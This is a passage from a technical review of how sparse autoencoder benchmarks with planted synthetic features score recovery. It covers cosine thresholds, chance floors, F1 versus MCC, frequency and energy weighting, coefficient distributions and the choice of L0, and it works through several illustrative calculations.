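| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | Oozeer and colleagues (planned) |

Korznikov and colleagues give no reason for using a threshold of 0.8 to count recovered features. Oozeer and colleagues planned a test with one-to-one pairing and a threshold of 0.7, but had not yet run it because their new SAE variant was not training properly on the artificial data.

A latent can match two perpendicular features at a cosine threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Its squared cosines with a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so it can match only one of them when the threshold is above about 0.71. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it passes the 0.7 threshold for both. One-to-one pairing prevents such a latent from counting twice, but it still counts once, although it represents neither feature cleanly.

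The more the planted directions overlap, the higher the threshold must be to exclude these mixtures. If the cosine between two directions is ρ, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, the average planted direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, so a halfway latent scores 0.82 and passes their threshold for both features. On SynthSAEBench, where that average is about 0.15, a halfway latent would score 0.76 and fall below that threshold.

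These illustrative calculations appear in neither paper. They show that 0.8 is a more lenient threshold in crowded data. This can't explain why BatchTopK fails almost completely there, because a more lenient threshold can only raise the count.

TopK's lead over the other three variants seems to hold whether matches are scored with a threshold or a mean, since TopK came first by recovery rate on the independent features and by MMCS on SynthSAEBench. The evidence would be stronger if Korznikov and colleagues had published both scores for the same SAEs.

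### The chance floor

An SAE with random directions still scores above zero. In D dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√D in size, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. But pairing selects the largest of thousands of cosines, which is much bigger than the typical one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution. The squared cosine of two random directions follows a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution. If F is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that none of n random directions has an absolute cosine above x with a given direction is

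[F(x²)]ⁿ

The expected maximum is approximately √(2 ln n / D), which gives 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and 0.16 for 16,384 directions in 768. The exact averages are slightly lower, about 0.36 and 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the approximation √(ln N / D), which leaves out the factor of 2 and yields 0.11 for their benchmark, compared with their exact value of 0.15.

Because of this floor, the same mean similarity can represent different amounts of learning. A mean of 0.5 is only 0.14 above chance in the smaller space, but 0.35 above chance in the larger one. One possible correction is

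(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

which turns the two scores of 0.5 into 0.22 and 0.41. This correction can't change the order of SAEs with the same width on the same data, since they all have the same floor. Width itself has little effect. On SynthSAEBench, quadrupling the number of latents from 4,096 to 16,384 raises the floor for MMCS from about 0.14 to 0.15.

When the cosine threshold is high, practically no features pass by luck. A random direction in D dimensions reaches a cosine of t with a given direction with probability at most exp(−Dt²/2), a bound that Korznikov and colleagues use in a separate argument about randomly initialised SAEs. For t = 0.8 in 100 dimensions, the bound is about one in 80 trillion.

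The floor also appears when researchers compare SAEs with one another instead of with planted features. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a research update, measured how similar latents are to their nearest counterparts in larger SAEs. The similarities had two peaks, near 0.3 and near 1, and the lower group had the same distribution as random vectors. If half the latents were at each peak, the mean would be 0.65, which describes neither group. A recovery rate at any threshold between the peaks would be more informative because it would show that half the latents had a match.

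### Directions and firing

All the scores so far use only the decoder directions, whereas the firing F1 depends on when each latent fires. For a latent and the planted feature paired with it,

precision = (samples where both are active) / (samples where the latent fires)

recall = (samples where both are active) / (samples where the feature is active)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

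Suppose a feature is active in 100 samples and a latent has exactly its direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 regardless of the latent's threshold. If the threshold is too high and the latent fires only in the 50 samples where the feature is strongest, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If the threshold is too low and the latent fires in all 100 samples plus 300 others, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40.

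This difference affects which sparsity setting looks best. Chanin trained five SAE variants at seven L0 values from 15 to 45 on SynthSAEBench. For four of the variants, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, and for Matryoshka it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rose gently or levelled off over the same range. Extra firing lowers precision but doesn't necessarily make the learned directions worse, so choosing L0 by F1 would generally give a lower value than choosing it by MCC.

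F1 also needs its own pairing rule. In the SynthSAEBench paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the planted feature whose direction has the largest absolute cosine with the latent's decoder direction. Chanin's later audit calls the partner the "best-correlated" feature, which could refer to directions or activations. It more likely means cosine, because the audit presents the score as one that SynthSAEBench provides.

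Pairing by cosine and pairing by activation often agree. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found a high correlation between decoder similarity and activation similarity for pairs of similar latents. The two rules can disagree sharply when a latent mixes two features. In an invented example, a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.75 with feature 1 and 0.66 with feature 2, but the latent fires in exactly the 100 samples where feature 2 is active. Feature 1 is active in 1,000 samples, including 10 of those 100. Pairing by activation selects feature 2 and gives an F1 of 1, while pairing by cosine selects feature 1 and gives an F1 of about 0.02.

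One of the audit's deliberately damaged SAEs would show which pairing rule F1 uses. Chanin made it by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a trained SAE. Its MCC must equal the original's, because the set of directions is unchanged. F1 should drop sharply if it uses cosine pairing, since most latents now have another latent's direction. It can't change if it uses activation pairing, so the shuffled SAE would match the original on both ground-truth scores.

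The choice between scoring directions and scoring firing also affects which proxy scores for real models appear valid. Chanin tested whether several proxy scores agree with ground truth across 35 trained SAEs. One proxy, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents most relevant to one concept and checks whether this degrades a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related concepts. When the test removed 500 latents and used features among the 4,096 most frequent, its rank correlation was +0.60 with MCC but −0.49 with F1. Chanin counts agreement with either score as a success because the two measure different aspects of quality. Chanin still rejects this proxy, partly because its correlation with MCC is about zero at the standard setting of 10 latents.

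## Counting features equally or by how often they fire

After deciding which planted features a method has recovered, a benchmark designer still has to decide how much each one counts. Let rᵢ be 1 if the method recovers feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be that feature's weight. The score is

score = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary recovery rate. If wᵢ is pᵢ, the fraction of samples in which feature i is active, the score is the share of all firings that belong to recovered features. A third option is to weight by energy, which also takes strength into account:

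wᵢ = pᵢ × (mean squared strength of feature i when active)

In SynthSAEBench, features vary 800-fold in frequency but about 1,200-fold in energy, because common features are also somewhat stronger. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, all features have strengths drawn from the same distribution, so weighting by firing frequency and weighting by energy give the same score.

SynthSAEBench's own scores average over latents, so they use none of these weightings. Chanin's perfect oracle holds the most frequent quarter of the features, which accounts for about 74% of the firings. An SAE that held the rarest quarter would get the same perfect score, but its features would account for less than 9% of the firings. These firing shares are illustrative calculations, not results from the audit.

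### A reversal with log-uniform frequencies

In the variable version of their data, Korznikov and colleagues draw frequencies log-uniformly between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2. If the features are ranked from most to least frequent, a feature that is a fraction u of the way down the list has a frequency of about

p(u) = 10^(−1.2 − 4.3u)

The frequency halves with every 7% of the list. Adding up the frequencies gives the share of all firings that comes from the most frequent fraction f of the features:

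F(f) = (1 − 10^(−4.3f)) / (1 − 10^(−4.3))

The most frequent 8% of features account for 55% of firings, and the most frequent 43% account for 99%. If each SAE recovered the most frequent features first, the measured recovery rates of 7–9% and 43% would correspond to about 50–59% and 99% of firings. Counting by firings would then shrink the gap between TopK and the other variants from fivefold to less than twofold.

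Weighting can also change which method wins. Suppose hypothetical method A recovers the most frequent 8% of features, while hypothetical method B recovers those ranked between 10% and 40% by frequency. The figures are illustrative calculations from the formula.

| Weight of each feature | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 30% | B |
| Square root of frequency | 33% | 47% | B |
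| Frequency | 55% | 35% | A |
| Energy, with equal strengths | 55% | 35% | A |

The two methods tie when each feature is weighted by its frequency raised to the power 0.72. Nothing about the data makes that exponent special, so the winner depends on how strongly the designer favours common features.

A simple check shows when such a reversal is impossible. Number the features from most to least frequent, and let R_k be how many of the first k a method recovers. The numerator of the score can then be rewritten as

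Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ = Σ_k (w_k − w_{k+1}) R_k

where the weight after the last feature is zero. If no feature has a larger weight than a more frequent one, every difference in brackets is zero or positive. A method that is level or ahead on R_k for every k therefore can't lose under any such weighting, including equal weights. Methods A and B fail this check, because A is ahead until k reaches 18% of the features and B is ahead after that.

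TopK probably leads under both ways of counting, because all four variants mainly recovered the most frequent features and TopK recovered features much further down the frequency ranking. The order of the other three is less certain, because Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the other two but missed some of the most frequent ones. In an invented example of this kind, one SAE recovers the features ranked between 2% and 11% by frequency, and another recovers the top 7%. The first wins by 9% to 7% when features count equally but loses by 48% to 50% when they are weighted by how often they fire.

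### Explained variance as an energy-weighted score

Explained variance contains no explicit weights, but it often behaves as if it did. Suppose the planted directions are perpendicular and the features are independent. The SAE reconstructs each recovered feature exactly, and its decoder offset supplies the average contribution of the rest. Each missed feature then adds the variance of its coefficient to the squared error:

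pᵢmᵢ − (pᵢμᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the mean squared strength of the feature when active, and μᵢ is its mean strength. The second term is small for rare features. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues it is never more than about 6% of the first, although it reaches about 40% for the most common feature on SynthSAEBench. Without it,

explained variance ≈ Σᵢ pᵢmᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ

which is the energy-weighted score.

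SAE training therefore favours the same features as an energy-weighted score. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this for an SAE in which each latent serves only one feature and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Its expected loss is

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to feature i and Lᵢ is the resulting loss when that feature is active. In the simplest case, every active feature has strength 1. The loss on an active feature is then 1 if it has no latent, and λ, the price of using a latent, if it has one. Provided λ is below 1, an SAE with N latents does best by learning the N most frequent features.

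Michaud and colleagues then assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). Under this assumption, the loss from unlearned features falls in proportion to N^−α. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the number of latents quadruples the number of features learned but only halves that loss. The unweighted score would therefore show a much larger improvement than the loss.

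#### How overlap breaks the equality

When planted directions overlap, a good reconstruction no longer requires the right features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive the difference between the error in the reconstructed sample and the error in the coefficients. If the columns of the matrix D are the planted directions, c holds the true coefficients and z holds the estimated ones, then

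‖D(c − z)‖² − ‖c − z‖² = (c − z)ᵀ(DᵀD − I)(c − z)

The entries of DᵀD − I are the overlaps between different planted directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the overlaps are all zero and the two errors are equal.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the sample (0.5, 0.2). A ReLU encoder built from the planted directions returns the coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the sample perfectly, although the second and third are each too small by 0.8.

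Latents that match no planted feature can also reconstruct data when there are many latents and few dimensions. This is clearest in the constant-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, because all three weightings give the same score there. BatchTopK scores about 0.1% but explains 67% of the variance. The chance floor may explain this gap. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a single unrelated latent can capture about 12% of a sample's squared length, and the SAE uses 20 latents on average.

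Explained variance can also be lower than the energy-weighted score, because a latent that barely passes the 0.8 threshold counts as a full match but reproduces at most about 64% of its feature's energy. Errors in the latent's activations reduce that share further. In the variable version, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four SAE variants, below TopK's energy-weighted score but above the other three variants' scores. In these data, explained variance can't replace any of the three weighted scores.

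### The frequency-invariant reconstruction error

Instead of counting matches, a designer can measure how well the SAE reconstructs each planted feature and then average over features. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, call their version of this the Frequency-Invariant Feature Reconstruction (FIFR) error. It first pairs latents and planted features in the same way as MCC. For feature j and its paired latent, the error is

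eⱼ = Σₙ ‖cₙⱼdⱼ − zₙⱼwⱼ‖² / Σₙ ‖cₙⱼdⱼ‖²

Both sums run over the samples n in which feature j is active. The planted feature contributes cₙⱼdⱼ to sample n, and the latent contributes zₙⱼwⱼ, where zₙⱼ is its activation and wⱼ is its decoder direction. The FIFR error is the unweighted average of eⱼ over all features that are active at least once.

Dividing by the feature's energy removes the influence of its frequency and strength. A perfect latent has an error of 0, and one that doesn't activate whenever its feature is active has an error of 1. If a latent's direction has cosine s with the planted one, its error can't be lower than 1 − s², or 0.36 for a cosine of 0.8. Even a latent with the right direction has an error of 1 if its activations are twice the correct size.

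Wang and colleagues tested the measure on 32 planted directions in 16 dimensions, with three active in each of 50,000 samples. They trained several SAE variants, including TopK, Matryoshka and their own ordered design, and varied how unequal the feature frequencies were. For each variant they also measured stability, which is essentially the MCC between learned and planted directions.

The FIFR error tracked stability across variants and frequency distributions much better than the ordinary mean squared error did. When TopK or the ordered SAE had about the same FIFR error as a standard SAE, it recovered the planted directions about as well, even though their mean squared errors differed. The mean squared error could be low even when the SAE fitted rare features poorly, because those features contributed little to it.

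This agreement is partly built in, because stability and the FIFR error both give every feature the same weight, and a poor directional match sets a minimum on the error. The experiment therefore shows that mean squared error is a poor guide to unweighted recovery, but it can't show that unweighted recovery is the right goal.

The FIFR error also doesn't count false alarms, because it uses only samples where the planted feature is active. Suppose a feature always has strength 2 and is active in 1% of samples. A latent with the right direction that outputs 2 in every sample would have an error of 0, although 99% of its firings would be wrong. A designer who uses this measure should also report precision.

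Equal weighting also requires a large enough test set. By an illustrative calculation, about 14% of the planted features would never fire in 50,000 samples with the log-uniform frequencies used by Korznikov and colleagues. The FIFR error would leave these features out of the average, so the rarest features would have no weight. A score based only on directions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which features fire in the test set.

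### Weights in the training loss

A designer can also apply weights during training, which changes what the SAE learns. Cui and colleagues do this in their reweighted SAE, which minimises

‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²

Here Γ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per input coordinate. In their theory, coordinates that represent few features should get larger weights, and coordinates where many features interfere should get smaller ones. Nobody knows which coordinates are which in a real model, so they use each coordinate's variance as a proxy.

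On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE estimated the true coefficients more accurately than a standard SAE when many features were active at once. The two reconstructed the input about equally well. In the language model Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the auto-interpretability score, averaged over twelve layers, by 3.8 percentage points. This score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that the latents are more accurate.

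These weights don't make rare features count equally, because they apply to coordinates, and a feature with a randomly chosen direction is spread over all of them. No single weight can pick out a rare feature. If each feature had its own coordinate, weighting by variance would favour frequent and strong features even more than the ordinary loss does.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, put the weights on samples instead, with the aim of learning rare concepts. They fine-tune a general SAE on text from one subject, such as physics, and can replace the average loss with a "tilted" loss:

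(1/t) log[(1/N) Σₙ exp(t × lossₙ)]

N is the number of samples in the batch and t is the strength of the tilt. The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when t is close to zero, and approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. During training, each sample's influence is proportional to exp(t × lossₙ), so with t = 1, two samples with losses of 1 and 3 have 12% and 88% of the influence.

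If the SAE reconstructs a sample badly because it lacks a latent for a rare feature, the tilted loss gives that sample more weight. But a sample can also have a high loss because it contains unusually many features or a lot of noise, so the method gives more weight to high-loss samples in general, not only those with rare features. Muhamed and colleagues also report that the tilted loss covers more concepts but gives less precise control over each one.

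### Choosing a weighting for a purpose

The case for equal weights is strongest when researchers are looking for unusual behaviour. Muhamed and colleagues argue that rare features may represent safety risks, and that SAEs trained to minimise average loss tend to miss them. A feature for deception might be active in very few samples but still be the one an auditor most needs to find. A score that weights features by how often they fire would hardly change if the SAE missed it.

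But rarity is a poor measure of importance. Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very large SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for its coffee shops or street intersections. Equal weighting would count a missing coffee-shop feature as heavily as a missing deception feature. The designer of a planted-feature benchmark can avoid this by marking some rare features as critical and reporting their recovery separately.

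The designer also chooses how many rare features to include, which strongly affects an unweighted score. Suppose Korznikov and colleagues had added another 3,200 features to their variable data, each active in one sample in 300,000. The average sample would contain only about 0.01 more active features. If no SAE found the new ones, TopK's recovery rate would fall from 43% to about 21%, while its firing-weighted score would barely change. The SAEs would still rank in the same order, but an unweighted recovery rate means little without knowing how often the features fire.

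Frequent features matter more to a researcher who wants to describe or replace a model's ordinary activations, because they supply most of the energy in those activations. In the log-uniform example, the rarest 57% of features together supply about 1% of the energy. Missing all of them would hardly affect the reconstruction of a typical sample, so weighting features by energy suits this purpose.

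The best weighting depends on how a missed feature causes harm. If the harm occurs once, because an auditor never learns that the model has some ability, the weight shouldn't depend on frequency. If the harm occurs every time the feature fires, as with a monitor that labels ordinary text, the weight should be the frequency multiplied by the harm from each miss. If the harm grows with the size of the error in the reconstructed activation, weighting by energy is better. For a researcher who only wants to compare how well algorithms learn directions, equal weights are reasonable, preferably with a separate score for each frequency range.

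Sometimes the choice of weighting doesn't change the result. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then measured how often the latent fired on them. Latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents fired on 92–94% of the new texts on average, compared with 85–87% for SAEs with a million. The wider SAEs still scored lower after Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents to give every SAE the same frequency distribution, so differences in frequency alone don't explain the gap.

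That check omits the rarest latents. Tian and colleagues scored only latents with at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and they acknowledge that this may exclude important rare features. Reweighting can't restore the excluded latents, so the result holds only for those that meet the threshold.

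## The distribution of coefficients and the number of active features

To generate coefficients, a benchmark designer must choose how strong each planted feature is when active, how often it is active, and how many features are active in one sample. These choices can change the ranking of SAE variants even when the planted directions and scoring rules stay the same.

### Laws for strength and frequency

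The table lists common laws for strength. The last column is an illustrative calculation of how many weak firings each law produces.

| Law | How it produces a strength | Example setting | Firings below half the average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same value every time | any value | 0% |
| Rectified Gaussian | A normal draw around a positive mean, with negative values set to zero | standard deviation a tenth of the mean | almost 0% |
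| Log-normal | The exponential of a normal draw | standard deviation 0.5 on the log scale | 13% |
| Shifted exponential | A fixed minimum plus an exponential draw | minimum a quarter of the mean | 28% |
| Gaussian | A normal draw around zero | any width | 31%, ignoring signs |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew coefficients from a rectified Gaussian in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) and again in SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues used a log-normal distribution. Song, Muhamed and colleagues used a Gaussian in *Position* (2025), so their coefficients are negative as often as positive.

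SynthSAEBench offers feature frequencies that are equal, random, linearly declining or, by default, Zipfian, with the i-th feature's frequency proportional to i^−α. A larger α makes the frequencies more unequal. Song and colleagues instead applied a Zipf law to groups of features. They divided 800 features into 10 clusters, picked one cluster for each sample and activated eight features from it. In a TopK SAE with only 80 latents, each cluster's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. A cluster twice as frequent as another therefore got about 2.6 times as many latents, and the SAE recovered its features better.

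### Fixed and random counts

If the generator switches each feature on independently, the number of active features varies from sample to sample. In the constant-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, it averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Other generators pick exactly k features for every sample.

Fixing the number of active features also affects their correlations and can make their frequencies less unequal. When every feature is equally likely, choosing exactly k out of N gives each pair a correlation of −1/(N − 1), because one feature's presence leaves fewer places for the rest. Wang and colleagues draw five different features out of 100 for each sample, with Zipf weights that make the first feature 250 times as likely as the last to be picked in a single draw. Because no feature can be picked twice in a sample, the ratio of their frequencies falls to about 120. By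 a rough calculation, the first is active in about 83% of samples and the last in about 0.7%.

Some theory applies only to certain distributions of the number of active features. In the simplified loss of Tang and colleagues, each feature's weight is its mean squared strength times the probability that it is active alone. If every sample has exactly three active features, every weight is zero and the loss has nothing to minimise.

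TopK suits a fixed number of active features because it uses the same number of latents in every sample. BatchTopK suits a varying number, but it needs feature strengths to be comparable across samples because it keeps the largest activations in the whole batch. The invented example below shows both cases, with two samples per batch and k = 2. The numbers are the activations before selection. Latents for inactive features have small positive values because their directions overlap with those of active features.

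| Batch | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying count | active: 2.0; inactive: 0.3, 0.1 | active: 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | all correct |
| Fixed count, unequal strengths | active: 4.0, 3.0; inactive: 0.8 | active: 1.0, 0.5; inactive: 0.2 | all correct | 1 miss, 1 false alarm |

In the second batch, BatchTopK keeps 4.0, 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8, so a false reading in the strong sample displaces a real feature in the weak one. If all the active features had the same strength, BatchTopK would make no mistakes there either.

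TopK assumes a fixed number of active features, but variation in that number does it little harm. In an illustrative calculation using the counts in the constant-frequency data, a TopK SAE that always ranked the active features first would miss only about 9% of firings. This helps explain how TopK could recover 99.9% of the directions in data that don't match its assumption.

The theoretical case for TopK relies on a limit on how many features are active in each sample. Song and colleagues use a uniqueness theorem for data in which each sample combines at most k directions. If no two different combinations of that size give the same vector, and the samples are varied enough, then any two dictionaries that rebuild the data perfectly with k directions per sample must be the same apart from order and scale. When features switch on independently, the number active in a sample can exceed k. In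 the constant-frequency data, about 44% of samples have more than 20 active features, so an SAE that has learned the planted directions can't rebuild those samples exactly with 20 latents.

Song and colleagues tested the prediction on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active in each of 50,000 samples. With k set to the true value, TopK reached an MCC of 0.97, while a standard SAE with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. They did not include BatchTopK, so the result doesn't show whether TopK did better because it fixes the count for each sample.

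Their Gaussian strengths may also have favoured TopK. The TopK encoder in their proof keeps the signs of activations, so it needs only one latent per feature, while a ReLU encoder needs two. If the experiment used the same encoder as the proof, then 16 latents were enough for TopK, but the standard SAE needed 32. Rerunning the comparison with only positive strengths would show how much of the gap comes from the negative ones.

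### How a wide spread of strengths hides weak firings

A latent needs a threshold to filter out the small readings that other features cause. Suppose a threshold of 1 is just high enough. If the feature always has strength 2, the latent detects it every time. If strengths follow a Gaussian with the signs removed and the same average, 31% of firings fall below the threshold, so recall can't exceed about 0.69 even if the latent has exactly the right direction.

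Lowering the threshold would barely reduce the SAE's reconstruction loss, because those 31% of firings carry only 1.6% of the feature's energy. The strongest firings have most of the influence on the learned direction, and in those samples the feature stands out clearly from the others. A wide spread of strengths can therefore make directions easier to learn but firings harder to detect.

In experiments on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's strength the same standard deviation, raised that standard deviation from 0.5 to 10, and trained each SAE variant at an L0 of 25. As the standard deviation increased, MCC rose and F1 fell for every variant. Explained variance also fell when the standard deviation was large.

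The ranking by MCC changed too. At the widest spreads, the plain L1 SAE had the highest MCC of all the variants, although it had the lowest on the standard benchmark. Matryoshka's lead in MCC therefore depends on strengths that vary little. The authors say they don't know why L1 does so well here.

The experiment changed the number of active features as well as the spread of their strengths. Average strengths before rectification are between 4 and 5, so with a standard deviation of 10, roughly a third of the draws are negative and become zero. By an illustrative calculation, the number of features present among the 4,096 most frequent falls from about 25 per sample to 17 or fewer. The SAEs still had an L0 of 25, so extra latents had to fire, which lowers precision. Fewer active features also means less interference, which may have helped MCC.

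The definition of a firing also matters. The paper counts a feature as firing once the generator has selected it, before drawing its strength. If the code does the same, about 31% of a common feature's recorded firings have zero strength at the widest setting. Even a detector that perfectly identified nonzero strengths would then have an F1 of about 0.82. Repeating the experiment with log-normal strengths, which are never zero, would separate the effect of weak firings from that of zero-strength ones.

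Changing the frequencies affected the ranking less. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled down all firing probabilities and reduced the SAEs' L0 in proportion, Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

### Rare or frequent, strong or weak

Frequency and strength can have opposite effects on how easily an SAE learns a feature. Oozeer and colleagues suspect that BatchTopK favours rare features with very strong activations over weaker features that are active more regularly. They call this an "activation lottery". Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, scores every latent over the whole batch, for instance by the total size of its activations. BatchTopK then selects only from the highest-scoring latents.

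To test the idea, 1,024 features were planted in 256 dimensions and divided into four groups. Rare features are active in 2% of samples and frequent ones in 20%. Strengths are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for strong features and 0.2 for weak ones. The last two columns are illustrative calculations from these settings.

| Group | Number of features | Share of all firings | Share of energy |
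|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 265 | 5% | 10% |
| Frequent and strong | 237 | 45% | 86% |
| Rare and weak | 288 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Frequent and weak | 234 | 44% | 3% |

This design can separate weighting by firings from weighting by energy, which give the same score in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. A method that recovered only the rare, strong features would score 5% by firings and 10% by energy. One that recovered only the frequent, weak features would score 44% by firings and 3% by energy, so the weighting decides which method wins.

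The stated frequencies imply about 105 active features per sample, but Oozeer and colleagues report an L0 of 61.5. The frequent features were probably active in about 11% of samples rather than 20%. This wouldn't change the outcome of either comparison between the two methods.

Because of problems training Sampled-SAE, Oozeer and colleagues have published no recovery figures for the four groups. They report only that BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance. An SAE could miss all 288 rare, weak features and lose less than 1% of the energy, so this figure doesn't show whether BatchTopK recovered them. The activation lottery therefore remains untested on planted features.

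### Two toy models for ordered SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested their ordered SAE on two toy models and got quite different results. The ordered SAE is a Matryoshka SAE whose groups grow by one latent at a time, which is meant to order the latents by how often their features fire.

| | 100-feature model | 32-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 80 | 16 |
| Active features per sample | exactly 5 | exactly 3 |
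| Samples | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Frequencies | Zipf weights, exponent 1.2 | Zipf, with a range of exponents |
| Strengths | Gaussian with signs removed | Gaussian |
| Latents frozen one at a time in training | yes | no |
| Recovery by the ordered SAE | 0.814 | about 0.9 when frequencies are nearly equal |
| Recovery by TopK and Matryoshka | 0.479 to 0.502 | about 0.9 when frequencies are nearly equal |
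| Reconstruction error of the ordered SAE | lowest of all | higher than TopK and a standard SAE |

Recovery here is essentially MCC. The low error in the 100-feature model surprised Wang and colleagues, so they added the 32-feature model as a check and also tested the FIFR error on it. The 32-feature model follows the recipe of Song and colleagues. The ordered SAE has to satisfy extra constraints, so one would expect it to reconstruct slightly worse than TopK, and in the 32-feature model it did.

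The coefficients are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both models have fixed counts and Zipf frequencies, and in the 32-feature model the ordered SAE continued to score about the same as the others as the frequencies became more unequal. The 100-feature model should also be easier for TopK, because it has 1.25 features per dimension, compared with 2 in the 32-feature model. Yet TopK scored 0.479 there, and random directions would score up to about 0.3.

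Training is a more likely cause. In the 100-feature model, Wang and colleagues froze the latents one at a time, starting with the first, so that later latents could keep learning after earlier ones had settled. They also gradually lowered k, usually from 100, to a final value of 5. They report that freezing improved recovery in this model. They did not freeze latents in the 32-feature model, but they suggest that doing so could reduce the ordered SAE's error in future work.

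If they also froze latents in the other SAEs, as their description suggests, the procedure may have worsened those SAEs' results. Nothing in a plain TopK SAE makes it learn its first latent first, so a fixed schedule could freeze latents before they have learned a feature. TopK can represent any dictionary that the ordered SAE can, but its reconstruction error was about 3.5 times that of the ordered SAE, so its training must have stopped well short of the best available solution. The lead of 0.814 to 0.5 is good evidence for the ordered design combined with its training procedure, but weak evidence for the design alone.

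### When the SAE's L0 differs from the planted L0

The designer of a benchmark knows how many features are active on average and can give every SAE the matching L0. Researchers working on real models can't do this, and they often treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that a wrong L0 can make an SAE learn wrong directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, they mixed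 in a negative amount of it. When there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

A small example, using probabilities from the paper's proof, shows why mixing features can lower reconstruction error. Feature 1 is active alone in 40% of samples, features 1 and 2 are active together in another 40%, and the rest are empty. All strengths are 1, and the SAE has two latents but may use only one per sample. With the planted directions, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when that feature is active alone but loses one of the two features whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. If its second latent instead points halfway between the two features, its error falls to zero, although its MCC is only 0.85.

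The proof covers the extreme case of one latent per sample, where mixing lowers the error if the two features ever occur together, whether or not they are correlated. The experiment without correlation shows that a milder shortage of active latents need not have this effect. Setting L0 slightly too low may therefore do less harm on a benchmark with independent features than on one with correlated features, such as SynthSAEBench.

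A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned the planted directions when its L0 matched the true value. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained a mixture of directions. With an L0 of 18 there was also mixing, but many latents were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one that held the true dictionary at the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. A benchmark that ranks SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed, low L0 would therefore rank the wrong dictionary above the right one.

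Whether L0 rises or falls during training also matters. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect ones. This suggests that lowering k gradually, as Wang and colleagues did, is safer than raising it. The result is also consistent with TopK recovering features better at k = 100 than at k = 20 on SynthSAEBench.

The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. By the same reasoning, the target for a 4,096-latent SAE on SynthSAEBench is about 25 rather than the full 34. Consistent with this, Matryoshka's F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

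Matching every SAE to the planted L0 gives them all information that is unavailable on a real model, and this may help some more than others. JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, whereas BatchTopK uses whatever L0 the researcher sets. A designer could instead require each method to set its own L0 without access to the planted features. To do this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several L0 values and measuring the average absolute cosine between each SAE's decoder directions. Latents that mix features share components, so their directions overlap more, and in the 50-feature model the average was lowest at the true L0. On language models the minimum was sometimes broad, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

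## Noise and overlap between planted directions

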